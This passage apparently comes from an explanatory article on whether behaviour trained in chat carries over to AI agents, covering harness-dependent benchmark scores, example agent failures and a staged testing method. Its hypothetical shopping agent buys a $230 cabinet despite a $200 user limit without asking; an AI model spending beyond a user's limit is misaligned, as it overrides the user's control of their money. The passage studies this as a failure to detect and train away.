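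A model that follows the format in every harness can still succeed more often in some than in others. Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed between 70.6% and 71.3% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in all three harnesses, but on a multilingual version its success rate ranged from 56.2% to 64.3%. On Terminal-Bench it scored 36.2% with one harness and 25.8% with another. Some of this gap probably comes from the harnesses themselves, because Claude Opus 4.5 also scored lower with the second one, at 51.7% compared with 57.3%.

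Wang and colleagues give a single-task example of each kind of failure. In the first, noise in the channels disrupted an agent that had to throw away two bars of soap, and six of its nine outputs lacked the required action tags. The first of those six named a permitted action, and the environment's parser accepted it once the researchers restored the tags. In the second example, the researchers had rounded the model's weights to 6 bits. The agent found the right blouse and chose the right colour and size, but then clicked the size 12 times in a row and never bought the blouse. Every click was valid, so a format check would not have caught the failure.

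A model can also complete an agent task in the right format but leave out something it learned only in chat. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that a model's answers predict its behaviour as an agent. It argues that agents differ from question-answering models in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

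Suppose a developer trains a model in chat to say that it would ask before exceeding a user's budget. The model then works as a shopping agent with a $200 limit, and the only cabinet it finds costs $230. If it asks the user, the behaviour has carried over. If it tries to ask but writes the call in the wrong format, the developer can train it on more tool formats. If it buys the cabinet with a correctly formatted action, more formats may not help, because the model already knows how to act in this harness. The developer would instead need training tasks in which the agent reaches a spending limit partway through and is rewarded for asking. Consistency training against sycophancy could leave the same gap if all the prompt pairs were chat questions.

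The developer could locate the failure by moving the same decision from chat to the shop in stages. In the first test, the developer asks the model in chat what it would do about the $230 cabinet. The second test adds the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, but the model still answers in words. In the third, the model must answer with a tool call, and in the fourth, the decision comes at the end of a real shopping session. In the last two tests, a person or a lenient program should judge the intended action separately from its format. If the model asks permission in the first three tests but buys the cabinet in the fourth, the tool format isn't the cause, and the developer should next examine the long history of searches and clicks.
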